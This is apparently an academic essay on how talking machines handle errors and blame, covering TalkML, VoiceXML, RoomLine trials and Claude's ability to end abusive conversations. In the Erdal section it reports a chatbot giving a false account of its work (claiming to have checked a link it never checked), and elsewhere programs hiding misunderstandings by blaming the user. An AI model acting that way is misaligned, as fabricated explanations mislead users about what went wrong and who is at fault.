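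He concluded that at least one kind of failure came from the systems' inability to handle mixed initiative, in which either party can direct the conversation. Telephone systems already had a limited form of it. If the system asked where the caller wanted to fly and she said "Brussels next Tuesday", it could fill in the date as well as the city. But this only let her give information early, and she still couldn't change what she and the system were doing.

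Suppose the system asks for her return date and she asks whether Monday would be cheaper. A travel agent would see why she asked and look up Monday's fares. A system that expects a date will treat her question as a failed answer and ask for the date again. Repeating the question implies that she is the one holding things up, although her question was reasonable. After a few rounds of this, it isn't surprising if she swears.

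The method finds some problems with little effort, but it misses others, such as when a caller politely gives up or hangs up satisfied with a ticket for the wrong day. Some people also swear at talking machines for fun, so swearing doesn't always indicate a problem. A designer who knows that there is "at least one species of failure" still doesn't know how common it is.

A more serious problem for the social-actor view is that a swear word shows the caller was annoyed, but not that she saw the machine as a partner that owed her better. People also swear at printers and stuck drawers. To show that the swearing was a sanction in Seedhouse's sense, an analyst needs earlier turns in which the caller asks for an explanation or gives a warning, as the Loebner judge did.

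Wallis also hoped to show that computational linguistics could have a future that didn't depend on ever larger collections of text. Instead, chatbots trained on enormous collections of text have largely solved the problem he found in 2008, and they now easily handle a customer who interrupts a booking to ask about Monday. But this doesn't settle what they should do when a customer blames them for something.

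### Objections from people who agree about language

People settle questions of fault by talking, but that doesn't mean a machine should take part. Some of the strongest objections come from writers who share most of Wallis's views about language.

Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores set out one of them in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). Winograd had earlier written SHRDLU, a program that moved simulated toy blocks and answered questions about what it had done. In a sample that Hutchens reprints, a user asks when it picked up a certain object, and then why. The program answers, "To get rid of it." When the user asks why it did that, it answers, "To clean off the red cube." Winograd had built a machine that gave reasons on demand, but he came to think that this was not enough.

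Winograd and Flores held, as Wallis does, that speaking is a way of acting. They thought people speak mainly to make commitments. Someone who makes a promise is committed to keeping it, and someone who states a fact is committed to backing it up if challenged. They argued that such commitments belong to people who live among others and have to answer to them. A computer can't make one, in their view, though it can pass on the commitments of the people who design and use it.

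"Apologies accepted" is a good test of this. A person who accepts an apology agrees to drop the matter, and can be criticised for bringing it up again later. The Loebner program had no grievance to drop. When a booking line promises a table, the restaurant is making the promise. If the line says "my mistake", then on this view either the restaurant is admitting a mistake or nobody is. The objection is strong against the idea that a machine can itself bear blame, but weaker against the idea that it can carry messages about blame between people.

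Reeves and Porcheron (2022), in *Conversational AI*, raise a more basic objection. They use conversation analysis, as Wallis does, but deny that such systems take part in conversations at all. (Stuart Reeves is not the Byron Reeves who wrote with Nass.) Their evidence comes from a month of audio recordings of several households using an Amazon Echo, the loudspeaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa.

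At a family dinner, a mother named Susan wondered aloud how to tell Alexa that she had bought some of the things on her shopping list. Saying Alexa's name activated the device, which interrupted her and read out the list. Between people, this would be a small offence, and someone might have objected or apologised. Susan was surprised but did neither, the family laughed, and everyone treated the interruption as the result of an accidental command. Her husband then told her what to say, leaving out the name to avoid activating Alexa again.

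In another recording, made at a party, Alexa was playing music that nobody wanted, and a guest called Nikos told it to shut up, which is a command it accepts. Isabel then told Alexa that Nikos apologised for being so rude. Alexa said hello and the music went on. Reeves and Porcheron think Isabel was teasing Nikos about his manners in front of the others, rather than being polite to Alexa. People were negotiating blame with each other and using the device to do it.

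They conclude that users regulate these devices, learning how loudly to speak, when to pause and how to avoid being heard, much as they learn the quirks of any household object. They would rather designers understood this work than tried to make machines better participants. Reeves (2022) adds a moral reason in a separate post, *Being Smart About Artificial Intelligence*. He writes that people who talk about AI tend to leave out the human effort behind it, which offers "a neat sidestep away from responsibility" for biased results. Shneiderman made a similar complaint about newspaper headlines.

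The recordings are a serious problem for Wallis's argument, because they show ordinary use and a mistake that drew no sanction. But Susan and Isabel had other people to talk to, whereas someone phoning a booking line usually has only the automated system. The Echo of the time could also give almost no reply to a complaint.

Chatbots can reply, and users do complain to them. Erdal's (2025) master's thesis, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, also uses conversation analysis. It examines 24 real conversations in which users spotted a chatbot's error and pursued it over several messages. Some users corrected the chatbot, some tested it with questions they already knew the answer to, and others asked whether it had made something up or complained to it. The user quoted in the title had asked for the web page with the drivers for a laptop and kept getting wrong links. Calling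 the chatbot both "a robot" and "mister" suggests that the user hadn't decided between the tool view and the social-actor view.

The chatbot told this user that the link might have changed since it last checked. This was the kind of answer the Loebner judge had wanted when she asked what was a pity, a reason for a puzzling remark, but it was false because the chatbot had never checked the link. Erdal chose conversations in which users pursued the error, so the thesis can't show how many users do. It does show that some people will hold a machine to account if it can answer back, even when nobody else is in the room, and that a fluent explanation from the machine may be worthless.

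### What a machine can know about the trouble

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, raised a practical difficulty that applies even if we set commitment aside. *Talk with Machines, Redux* (Suchman, 2021) reprints a 1986 talk about people using a photocopier with a built-in "expert" helper, which guessed what the user wanted to do, chose a plan for it and displayed the steps. Suchman filmed pairs of people who had never seen the machine, and had them make copies together so that they would talk about what they were doing.

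Suchman then sorted the recordings into columns. One held what the users said and did that the machine couldn't detect, and another held the little it could, such as pressed buttons and paper moving in and out of trays. The remaining columns held what the machine displayed and the designers' reasons for it. A person watching the film could usually tell what the users were trying to do, mostly from their talk. The machine registered their actions only "through a pin-hole", and treated each button press as a sign that the user was at the corresponding step of the plan. By comparing the columns, Suchman could find exactly where the users' actions and the machine's interpretation of them stopped matching.

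This matters for blame because anyone who helps to settle a dispute needs to know what happened. The copier could have reported truthfully that the user pressed the wrong button, but not that she did so because an instruction confused her, since only her talk showed that. Reports from a machine like this would therefore tend to support blaming the user.

Suchman also recalled Joseph Weizenbaum's comments on ELIZA, the chatbot he built in the 1960s, which imitated a psychotherapist. He wrote that one of its main aims had been to conceal its lack of understanding, and that a useful system would have to reveal its misunderstandings instead. Thirty years later, contestants for the Loebner Prize were still concealing their programs' misunderstandings. Whalen had found that judges disliked "I don't know" and were happier with an irrelevant remark. Asking the judge whether she was still learning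 to speak hid a failure by blaming her for it.

Unlike Reeves and Porcheron, Suchman was willing to call machines participants, but "resource-limited" ones. She concluded that designers should build alternatives to conversation instead of imitations of it, and in 2021 she still wanted them to work creatively with the differences between people and machines instead of hiding them. She also wrote then that there had been little progress towards systems capable of social interaction. This is no longer true, since current chatbots can ask users what they meant and point out their contradictions. But unless a chatbot is connected to other sources, its only evidence about the user is what they choose to type or show it, so Suchman's worry about one-sided evidence still applies.

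### The case for a social machine, and Wallis's reply

Kerstin Fischer, a linguist who studies how people work with robots, argues for social machines in *Why Collaborative Robots Must Be Social (and even Emotional) Actors*. People who work side by side coordinate through social signals, including displays of emotion, so a robot that never gives these signals is hard to work with over any length of time. She accepts that robots have no feelings behind the display, but says that much human display is also conventional and still works. For example, customers accept a waiter's apology that the soup has run out without checking whether he feels sorry.

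If a hospital robot bumps into a nurse, backs off and says "sorry", she learns that it detected the collision and will probably keep clear of her. That is useful whether or not the robot regrets anything. Fischer's argument is a good answer to people who call every machine apology a fraud. But it is about how people and robots get along, and it addresses fault only indirectly. The nurse still doesn't know, for example, whether someone set the robot's speed too high.

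Wallis can accept most of the objections, since his argument doesn't need the machine to have commitments of its own. Seedhouse's scheme also supports an argument he could make more strongly, that a designer can't stop a talking machine from assigning blame. Once a conversation has started, listeners look for a reason behind whatever comes next, including silence. "Apologies accepted" implied that the judge was at fault, though Hutchens can hardly have planned it for that moment. A travel line that keeps asking for a date also implies that its caller is at fault. If the machine's remarks are going to assign fault anyway, it is better for the designer to decide how.

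He also has an example of doing this well. In 2001 he telephoned a University of Melbourne system that gave directions around the campus, and asked it for a table for two that evening. The system was on trial, and a person was secretly playing the part of the machine. She replied, "You have called the University of Melbourne; How can I help?" She didn't accuse him or apologise, but her reply made it clear, in a way he could check, that the mistake was his. The same reply would work just as well from a program, even by Winograd and Flores's standards, because the university stands behind the statement. It is also close to what designers of good error messages recommend.

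That case is easy because the caller was wrong and the system only had to say what it was for. It is harder when the line has booked Thursday for a caller who said Tuesday, because one of them has to give way. In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Herbert Clark and Fischer argue that people take a social robot as a depiction of a character, as they would a ventriloquist's dummy, and understand that it acts on someone else's authority. A hotel's robot receptionist, for example, speaks for the hotel. On this reading, a booking line can speak for the restaurant as a human receptionist does, although a Canadian tribunal had to decide whether an airline was bound by what its chatbot told a customer. The line needs no special authority to record an objection, but it should admit fault only if the restaurant has agreed to honour the admission.

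## TalkML: a telephone system that explains itself, warns the caller and hangs up

TalkML is a language for writing telephone systems, in which Wallis tried to put these ideas about conversation into software. He proposed it as an alternative to VoiceXML, the industry standard. With VoiceXML, the designer has to write most of what happens when a conversation goes wrong, but TalkML has this behaviour built in, copied from what people do on the telephone.

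### A call as a form

*Voice Extensible Markup Language (VoiceXML) Version 2.0* (2004), the standard's official specification from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), treats a call as a form to fill in, with a field for each thing the company needs to know. Each field has a prompt for the system to speak and a grammar, which lists the replies the system will accept. The system speaks the first prompt, listens, stores the answer and moves on to the next empty field. Wallis calls this brilliantly conceived, because companies already dealt with their customers through forms.

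In one of W3C's examples, the system offers a caller coffee, tea, milk or nothing, and he asks for orange juice. This is a no-match, so the system replies that it didn't understand and repeats the question. If he had stayed silent past the time limit, the system would have registered a no-input and repeated the question without comment. W3C expects every VoiceXML platform to supply these two defaults, though each can choose its own wording.

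Dahl (2020), writing to a W3C mailing list on voice interaction, recalled that people in the business thought it poor design to let the platform's defaults handle these events. The speech-software company Nuance recommended that developers write their own response to every type of event. VoiceXML counts the failures at each question so that the reply can change. In a W3C example borrowed from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a caller has to give a code phrase to open the pod bay door. After one failure he hears a request to say it clearly, after two "This is your last chance", and after three "Entrance denied", and the program exits. In a similar example in Microsoft's documentation, the third silence ends the application.

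Telephone systems could warn callers and hang up on them long before TalkML, but designers had to write each warning by hand. If a designer forgot, callers kept hearing "I did not understand". Wallis wanted even the shortest script to include a reasonable response to trouble by default.

### "Hello?"

When a caller says nothing, TalkML behaves as if the line has gone dead. In Wallis's example, a system tells a caller that a card balance is £10.43, and the caller is silent for three seconds. The system says "Hello?" and the caller replies "one minute".

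Wallis argues that people on the telephone say goodbye before they hang up, so the obvious explanation for an unexpected silence is a fault on the line. When the system acts as though it has concluded this, it gives the caller a mistake to correct. He thinks the caller is compelled to correct it, because staying silent would mean refusing to continue the conversation.

The system doesn't have to understand her answer, because almost anything she says shows that she is still there and that it can wait a while longer. If she says nothing, it hangs up, and Wallis expects a caller who ignored "Hello?" to think this justified.

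Saying "Hello?" after a silence is probably the best piece of design in TalkML. It suggests that the telephone is at fault, so nobody has anything to apologise for, whereas repeating the question suggests that the caller was slow or wasn't listening. If the telephone is fine, little harm is done, since the caller can put things right in two words.

The system's weakness is that it gives the same explanation for every silence. Someone who has just learned that she has £10.43 left may be working out how to pay the rent, and in Wallis's other example the doctor's silence conveyed the bad news. A person would sometimes know not to say "Hello?" Hanging up is also harder to justify when the caller can't answer quickly, for instance because of a severe stammer.

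### When the caller wants something else

An unexpected remark is harder to handle, because the caller has said something and usually expects the system to make sense of it. TalkML checks whether the caller might be starting a different task that the system can do.

For this, Wallis borrowed belief-desire-intention, an established way of building software agents. It follows the everyday idea that people have beliefs about the world, want things, and commit to plans for getting them. The designer writes a library of plans, each for achieving some goal. When the program takes on a goal, it looks for a suitable plan and sticks to it unless an event gives it reason to reconsider.

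His worked example is a system that tells a knock-knock joke, which takes five turns and only works if the system keeps going until the punchline. The script has two plans. One tells the joke, in which the name at the door is "Wooden shoe" and the punchline is "Wooden shoe like to hear another joke?" The other thanks the caller, says goodbye and hangs up. The main part of the script then needs only a few lines to ask whether the caller wants to hear a joke, tell it if she says yes, and say goodbye.

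Each plan can also have a trigger, which is a list of phrases that suggest the caller wants that plan. Suppose the system asks "Want to hear a joke?" and the caller says "Bye". The grammar for this question accepts only yes or no, so in VoiceXML terms this is a no-match. Before treating it as a failure, TalkML compares "Bye" with the triggers of all its plans. It matches the trigger for the goodbye plan, so the system drops the joke and ends the call politely. (In Wallis's sample conversation it goes straight to "Good bye", though by his script it should thank her first.)

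Wallis admitted that this is a shallow way of recognising what people want. In theory, the system would model the caller's beliefs and plans and reason about which of them explained the remark, but he thought this too complicated for the conversations that telephone systems have. He also argued that recognising a goal is pointless if the system has no plan for dealing with it, so it may as well attach the triggers to the plans it has. He wrote that whether such a simple mechanism is good enough was an empirical question, and he left it to people with more resources.

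He exaggerates the contrast with VoiceXML, however, by describing its mixed initiative as applying only to data. VoiceXML also has links, which jump to another part of the system whenever the caller says certain phrases, so a careful designer could have let callers say goodbye at any point. TalkML's advantage is mostly convenience, because a designer can add a new plan and its trigger without changing the main script.

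Triggers matter for blame because they determine whether a caller can complain. Suppose the restaurant line has misheard Tuesday as Thursday and is now asking how many people are coming. The caller says, "No, I said Tuesday." This is not a number, so TalkML looks for a plan with a matching trigger. If the designer has written a plan for corrections, the line can go back and change the day. If not, it will treat her objection as an unreasonable remark. Wallis preferred a social actor because it could negotiate blame, but TalkML doesn't provide that ability by default. Somebody has to write it, and nobody had done so for RoomLine.

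### From an apology to a hang-up

If no plan fits, the system starts to treat the caller as the problem. Wallis demonstrates this with a script that only says hello and listens for a hello in return.

The system welcomes the caller to "Peter's greeting service", and the caller says, "have a banana." The system apologises and says it didn't get that. The caller says "banana?" and the system answers, "The purpose of this system is to say hello. How can I help?" After a third "banana!" it says, "Thank you for using this service." The caller offers it a gorilla and it says, "Good bye." When he says "gorilla?" it hangs up.

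At first the system accepts the blame, since "I didn't get that" leaves open the possibility that it misheard. Its next reply shifts the blame without accusing anybody, by telling the caller what he can reasonably ask for, so he can see for himself that bananas are not included. Wallis regards "Thank you for using this service" as a threat of sanction, because people begin to end a call that way. The system then carries out the threat by saying goodbye and hanging up.

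To make this work, the designer only has to fill in an element called "achieves", which every TalkML script must contain. It completes the sentence "The purpose of this system is to..." In the greeting service it is "say hello", and in the joke teller "tell a joke". A restaurant's would probably be "book a table". The system can use this phrase to explain its limits whenever a caller goes outside them, much as the person at the University of Melbourne did.

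This is a good rule for any conversational machine, including one that never hangs up. A caller who learns in one sentence what the line is for wastes less time, whether she rephrases her request or gives up.

Wallis describes a less honest way of setting limits. An automated taxi line spoke in a slightly tense manner over the sounds of a busy call centre. Callers felt they were talking to someone efficient with no time to spare, so they kept to the point. This probably worked, but it relied on a false impression, since no other callers were competing for the machine's attention. The "achieves" sentence is true and has much the same effect.

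The threat is harder to defend as communication. To many people "Thank you for using this service" is a polite formula, and callers may not hear a warning in it. The judge in the Loebner conversation was much clearer when she wrote that she felt compelled to insult the program. W3C's "This is your last chance" is ruder than Wallis's version, but its meaning is clearer. Wallis does say that the right way to threaten people depends on culture and on who has power over whom, and he leaves designers free to change how and when the system does it.

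Wallis is confident that anyone who had treated the machine like this would accept the result, and that seems right in the bananas case. But he didn't test the sequence on callers. The trial he reports measured whether people prefer a system that talks about its efforts to help.

### Callers who did nothing wrong

The greeting service's grammar contains two words, "hello" and "hi". A caller who says "good morning" produces a no-match, and if she says it again, the system tells her that its purpose is to say hello. A caller who says "hello" in an accent the recogniser handles badly may get the same response. TalkML gets the same no-match signal whether the caller is joking, has used ordinary words the designer forgot to include, or has been misheard.

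Wallis does deal with the forgotten words by making the designer responsible for writing plans for every case in which people would think a sanction unjustified. But more plans won't help a caller whose words the system never recognizes correctly.

The penalty falls disproportionately on callers whom the system often rejects. It hangs up on the fifth failure in a row, so if it rejects a caller's turns with probability *p*, and each failure is independent of the others, the chance that it cuts her off at a given question is *p*⁵. The figures of 10 and 60 per cent in the table are illustrative. The others are RoomLine's measured rates from 2005, for all its callers and for those who weren't native speakers of English.

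| Turns the system fails to interpret | Begins to close the call (3 failures) | Hangs up (5 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (illustrative) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 17.0% (RoomLine, all callers) | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 7,000 |
| 25.2% (RoomLine, non-native speakers) | about 1 in 60 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 60% (illustrative) | about 1 in 5 | about 1 in 13 |

A sixfold rise in the failure rate, from 10 to 60 per cent, makes a hang-up nearly 8,000 times as likely. Counting failures therefore protects most callers well, but works badly for the few whose speech the recogniser gets wrong most often. The gap is smaller in RoomLine's figures, but its non-native callers would still have been about seven times as likely as callers in general to be cut off.

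These figures are probably too low, because failures aren't independent. The caller's accent and the noise on the line are the same on the second attempt as on the first. Suppose the system rejects 60 per cent of first attempts, but after one rejection it rejects each further attempt 90 per cent of the time. The chance of a hang-up then rises from about 8 in 100 to 39 in 100. The figures also cover only one question. If there were four questions, failures were independent and the count restarted at each question, the system would hang up on a caller with a 60 per cent rejection rate about 28 times in 100. Many callers would also give up when they heard "Good bye", before the system hung up.

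The system also wrongly blames the caller it cuts off. She said hello, and it told her, in effect, that she was being unreasonable. By Wallis's test, a sanction is fair if other members of the community would think it justified. People who listened to a recording of the call would side with the caller, but people who read the system's log might side with the system, because the log would contain only five remarks that matched nothing.

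Designers could soften this without giving up Wallis's approach. VoiceXML systems accept key presses as well as speech, so after a second failure the line could invite the caller to type the date. On the third failure, it could transfer her to a person instead of thanking her for calling. The reply could also depend on how confidently the system recognised the caller's words. If it clearly recognised "banana", it could state its purpose. If it recognised nothing with confidence, it should go on apologising, since the fault may well be its own. A system that listens for only a short list of phrases can't easily make this distinction, but one with a general-purpose recogniser can.

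### What language models changed

TalkML's weakest step was finding a reason for an unexpected remark. Large language models are far better at this. If a chatbot offers coffee or tea and the user replies "orange juice", it will say there isn't any, and if the user replies "have a banana", it will usually play along.

Wallis (2024), in *LLMs and the Human Condition*, offered a theory of where this ability comes from. He had shifted his emphasis from intentions to practices, the shared routines that people learn by growing up in a society, such as shopping or queuing for a bus. He proposed that, at any moment, the people in a conversation are usually taking part in one such practice and can predict what comes next by remembering how it normally goes. A remark that doesn't fit has to make sense as an invitation to start another practice they all know, or the speaker risks sanction.

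Wallis illustrates the change with a conversation he had also used in the TalkML paper. A child tells his mother that he is hungry, and she asks whether he did a good job of his geography homework. She quizzes him on the capitals of Brazil and Venezuela before offering him cereal, and for most of the conversation she doesn't mention food. In the earlier paper Wallis said the child follows this because he knows what his mother wants. By 2024 Wallis thought the child needn't consider her mind at all, but recognises the homework routine and decides whether to go along with it or keep asking for food.

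On this theory, much of what people write down describes practices, and a language model learns from a great many descriptions of each. Given "I'm hungry", it selects the routine of a parent feeding a child and rewrites it to fit the rest of the prompt, for example by offering cereal if the prompt mentions that the child likes it. Wallis now sees VoiceXML's forms as representing business practices, and he thinks its developers were too busy filling in the slots to notice this.

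The paper is theoretical and contains no measurements. Wallis's account of what happens inside a language model is a conjecture, but it plausibly describes the difference in scale between the model and the joke teller. The joke teller had two plans and could make sense of an odd remark only if it matched one of them. A language model has something like a plan for almost anything people write about, so it seldom needs to apologise and state its purpose.

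This creates a new difficulty, because the no-match largely disappears. VoiceXML and TalkML could detect when they had failed to understand, but a language model nearly always finds some reading of what it receives and gives a fluent reply. If a bad line turns a caller's "seven people" into "lemon people", a model may ask whether they would like to see the dessert menu, and the restaurant will receive no error event. Failures that older systems detected can become misunderstandings, which those systems didn't detect either. The "achieves" sentence is still useful, because a model that can talk about anything needs instructions about what the restaurant offers. Without them, it may promise a birthday cake that the restaurant doesn't provide.

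### Claude's power to end a conversation

A machine that understands most of what people say has little reason to hang up over incomprehensible remarks, though it might still have reason to hang up over abuse. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two versions of its chatbot Claude the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat products, for a stated reason unrelated to keeping people on topic.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presents the conversation-ending feature mainly as part of the company's exploratory work on AI welfare. Anthropic wrote that it was highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status and wanted to take easy precautions in case it did. In tests before release, the company found that Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred not to help with harmful tasks, showed "a pattern of apparent distress" when users sought harmful content, and tended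 to end such conversations in simulations where it could. These findings cover the model's behavior and self-reports, so they don't settle whether it felt anything.

Claude's procedure for ending conversations resembles TalkML's. Claude is supposed to refuse and try to redirect the conversation several times, and to end it only as a last resort or when the user asks. But the penalty is much lighter than being hung up on. The user can't send new messages in that conversation, but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic also tells Claude not to end a conversation when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. TalkML has no such exception, so it would hang up on a frightened caller who couldn't make herself understood.

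Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the change on 8 October, and the rule took effect on 12 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the company told users that the rule covers only extreme cases, in which people are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* reported that Claude may end such conversations on the Claude.ai chat service and the programming tool Claude Code.

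Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, describes ending the conversation as the main means of enforcement and notes that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning people for abuse. However, the policy's general terms let Anthropic warn users, or suspend or end their access, if it suspects any breach, so a ban is possible. Ending the conversation began in 2025 as a way for the model to leave, but it now also enforces a rule against the user, which brings it closer to a sanction in Wallis's sense.

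The exemptions matter most to people dealing with a machine's mistakes. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, reports that the rule exempts ordinary frustration and pushback, as well as dark fiction and the testing of models. So someone may swear at Claude because it has just broken her program. This is a better rule than TalkML's, which penalises callers for failures that may be the system's own. However, the model the user is angry with still makes the judgement, and it might judge someone who has argued about a real mistake for an hour to be needlessly abusive. Anthropic invites people to report surprising endings. Goa also points out that nobody has published figures on how often Claude ends conversations, so outsiders can't work out how often it cuts off people who did nothing wrong.

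The welfare reason is contested too. Goa notes that Mustafa Suleyman and Pope Leo XIV have both publicly rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. Suleyman's argument against machines that seem conscious would count against this feature, since closing a chat in response to cruelty suggests that the AI is conscious. TalkML's hang-up doesn't depend on any view about this, because a restaurant is entitled to stop talking to a caller who keeps giving irrelevant replies, and its booking line can do so on its behalf.

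## Recovering from errors: trials with voice systems

The trial Wallis ran on callers tested a gentler idea than hanging up. Human telephone staff often fail to give callers what they want, yet callers abuse them less than they abuse machines. Wallis noticed that many staff talk about how they have tried to help. In 2014 he, Keeley Crockett and Clare Little built a machine meant to handle failure in the same way.

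### A service that talked about trying

One trial compared two telephone services for finding a staff member's number in a university department. Both gave callers the same information, but one also talked about its plans for finding the number. To keep the information equal, the researchers made sure everything this service tried would fail. In four of the five scenarios, callers couldn't get the number from either service. Students then filled in the User Experience Questionnaire, which is used to rate a product on six scales.

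The students gave higher ratings to the service that talked about its efforts. Wallis and Edmonds later wrote that it did significantly better than the other service, which followed best practice, and that its ratings were positive even though most calls failed. They attribute this to callers believing that the system wanted to help.

This result is hard to weigh because Wallis shows the scores only as a bar chart and doesn't say how many students took part. He concedes that "no sensible person would design an experiment with such a small sample" and explains that the trial was a rehearsal for a larger one.

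Wallis also misreads his statistics. He takes a significant result at the 95 per cent level to mean that a repeat trial has only one chance in twenty of coming out differently. It means that if callers really liked the two services equally, a difference this large would appear by chance less than one time in twenty. The chance of getting the same result again depends on the size of the real difference and the number of people in the trial. If the result only just reached significance, and the real difference is exactly what the team measured, a repeat of the same size would reach significance only about half the time. The mistake matters because Wallis gave the statistics as his reason for not repeating this trial.

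Even if callers did prefer the service that described its plans, its apparent wish to help may not have been the reason. It also gave them more to listen to, and may have seemed more novel or clearer about what was going on.

If a service truthfully tells a caller that it tried the department's office and got no answer, she knows not to ring the office herself and has a fair reason not to blame the service. In this trial, however, the team had arranged for every attempt to fail, so callers heard about efforts that could never have helped them. That is normal in an experiment, but a company that did the same could raise its satisfaction scores without helping anyone and escape blame it deserved. A better trial would describe real attempts, some of which worked.

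### Guides who could not hear

Wallis's team copied what people do when they can't help. In *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies* (2003), Skantze put a speech recogniser between two people to study what they do when they can't make out what the other said.

In each of eight pairs, one person had to find her way across a simulated campus on a computer screen, seeing only the part of the map around her. The other guided her from a complete map without knowing where she was. The guide couldn't hear her but read a speech recogniser's transcript of her words, with the doubtful ones in paler grey. He answered aloud through a device that disguised his voice. Both knew about this arrangement. The recogniser's word error rate was about 42 per cent, but the pairs still finished 80 per cent of the 40 routes within ten minutes.

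The guides seldom acted on a wrong interpretation. More often they realised that they had no idea what the walker had said. They were then about equally likely to admit it and ask her to repeat herself, carry on giving directions, or ask a question about where she was. For example, when a walker said that she was passing the wooden house, the guide read "yes crossing address now" and asked whether she could see a restaurant sign.

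After asking a question, guides failed to understand the walker's next remark less often than usual, whereas the other two responses made no difference. Skantze's fuller account, *Exploring non-understanding recovery*, gives a weaker statistical result than the 2003 paper, though chance would still produce it less than one time in a hundred. Walkers' replies to the questions were longer on average, so shorter answers don't explain the improvement. The fuller account suggests that questions about landmarks kept walkers to words the recogniser knew and gave the guide a better idea of what to expect.

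Skantze also asked the walkers how well they thought they had done. They felt less successful when the route took longer and when the guide more often admitted not understanding. The number of times the guide actually failed to understand had no detectable effect on how successful they felt. In interviews, most walkers said that the guide had almost always understood them, which was far from true.

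The finding about admissions is less certain than the one about questions. Skantze looked for links with seven possible factors, and the 40 conversations weren't independent because they came from only eight pairs, so the result quite possibly arose by chance. If the finding holds, it is a problem for two kinds of designers. Tool designers usually want a system to show how it has interpreted each action, but Skantze concluded that this rule may not suit speech. Designers who want a machine to negotiate blame need it to admit its failures, but these walkers were happier when the guide didn't admit his.

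The guides didn't tell walkers when they had failed to understand them, but this was less deceptive than it sounds, because a walker could still catch a wrong guess about where she was. When one guide read "street that there house", he told the walker to go round the wooden house. If she had been nowhere near a wooden house, she would have noticed at once and objected. But if a booking line guesses that a caller said Thursday and then asks for a telephone number, the caller can't tell from the question whether the guess was right.

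People also ask for clarification more often when exact words matter. Schlangen and Fernández inserted the same noise into different conversations between two people, and those who were dictating to each other asked for clarification much more often than those who were solving a problem together. Taking a booking involves both kinds of conversation, but giving a date is closer to dictation.

The experiment is also a warning for conversation analysts, because anyone who read only what the two people said to each other would think these guides understood far more than they did. Wallis's search through transcripts would miss any trouble that one speaker covers up.

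Skantze cites an experiment by Amalberti and colleagues in which callers asked an agent with a distorted voice for travel information. Some callers believed the agent was a computer, and others believed it was a person on a noisy line. The two groups spoke differently at first, but many of the differences disappeared with practice. Those who believed they were talking to a person cooperated more in solving problems, so a machine may get less help than Skantze's guides did.

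### Ten ways to respond

Bohus and Rudnicky tested something similar on a working machine, their conference-room booking system RoomLine. It had ten ways of responding when it couldn't interpret a caller. For one group of callers, it chose a response at random to make the comparison fair. Each caller attempted up to ten bookings, and the whole experiment produced 449 calls. They counted a response as successful if RoomLine correctly understood the caller's next turn.

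The table shows seven of the ten, with what RoomLine did after asking whether the caller wanted a small or a large room.

| Response | What RoomLine did | Next turn understood |
|---|---|---|
| Move on | Suggested a particular room instead | 64.4% |
| Full help | Summed up progress and listed possible answers | 58.5% |
| Short help | Listed possible answers only | 56.5% |
| Ask again | Repeated the question | 49.2% |
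| Report the failure | Told the caller that it wasn't sure it had understood | 35.7% |
| Ask for a repeat | "Can you please repeat that?" | 33.7% |
| Stay silent | Left the caller to work out that something was wrong | 31.2% |

The other three responses fell between 37 and 50 per cent. RoomLine used each response fewer than a hundred times, so small differences in the table mean little. The top three are statistically indistinguishable, but the gap between them and the bottom three is real.

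Bohus and Rudnicky describe moving on as ignoring the problem, and see it as support for Skantze's finding. Their example only partly fits this description, because RoomLine says "Sorry, I didn't catch that" before it suggests a room. The help messages also begin by admitting the failure. So an admission didn't prevent recovery. The most successful responses all gave the caller something new to use, such as a room to accept or refuse, or words that RoomLine would recognise. The least successful ones told her only that she hadn't been understood.

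By these results, TalkML's sequence of error replies starts badly. The first reply, an apology for not understanding the remark, resembles the responses at the bottom of the table. The second states what the system is for. This is closer to RoomLine's help, although that also gave sample answers. A designer who wanted callers to recover from errors might reverse the order.

Asking the caller to repeat can work well at the right moment. In the experiment's other group, a person listened to the calls and had a second or two to choose RoomLine's response. He asked for a repeat more often than he chose any other response, and it succeeded 53.0 per cent of the time. He could tell whether the problem was a noise, such as a slammed door, or wording RoomLine didn't recognise. Repeating the request is enough after a slammed door, but it is useless if the caller says "erase reservation" to a system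 that knows only "cancel" and "delete".

The person's choices helped non-native speakers of English, who had the most trouble. Their booking success rate rose from 31.6 to 57.4 per cent, while native speakers succeeded 85.2 per cent of the time in both groups. The gain shows what better choices could achieve, but RoomLine might not have been able to learn to make them, because the person could hear the callers and so had an advantage over any system of the time.

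Yet the non-native speakers he helped were no more satisfied than those he didn't, and both groups gave RoomLine an average of 2.67 out of 7. With only 12 non-native speakers in all, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the result contrasts with Wallis's trial, in which satisfaction rose although callers got no more of the numbers they wanted. A company that tracks only satisfaction might choose the service that describes its efforts over the one that completes more bookings.

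RoomLine rejected any interpretation with a low confidence score to avoid acting on mistakes. About 17 per cent of the failures it reported were turns it had interpreted correctly, so a caller who blamed herself for mumbling would sometimes have been wrong. Rejecting doubtful interpretations can still be worthwhile, because each misunderstanding reduced the chance of a successful booking about 2.2 times as much as a failure that RoomLine detected.

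### What both views need

A theory from psychology helps explain why "Can you please repeat that?" did so badly. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe how each speaker looks for evidence that the other has understood. They call this grounding, and say it continues until both people believe the listener has understood well enough for their present purpose.

Clark and Brennan give the example of a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, stumbling over the last word. "Have a car?" she says. "Yeah," he replies, and she says no. They argue that Alan hadn't managed to ask his question until Barbara had checked it. He first presented something for her to consider, and then he and Barbara worked together until she had accepted it.

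Barbara's check also showed Alan exactly which words she was unsure of, so he could resolve the doubt with one word. Clark and Brennan argue that people try to keep the total effort of both speakers low. A general request to repeat saves the listener effort but gives the speaker more work, and the speaker still doesn't know whether the trouble was noise, an unknown word or an impossible request.

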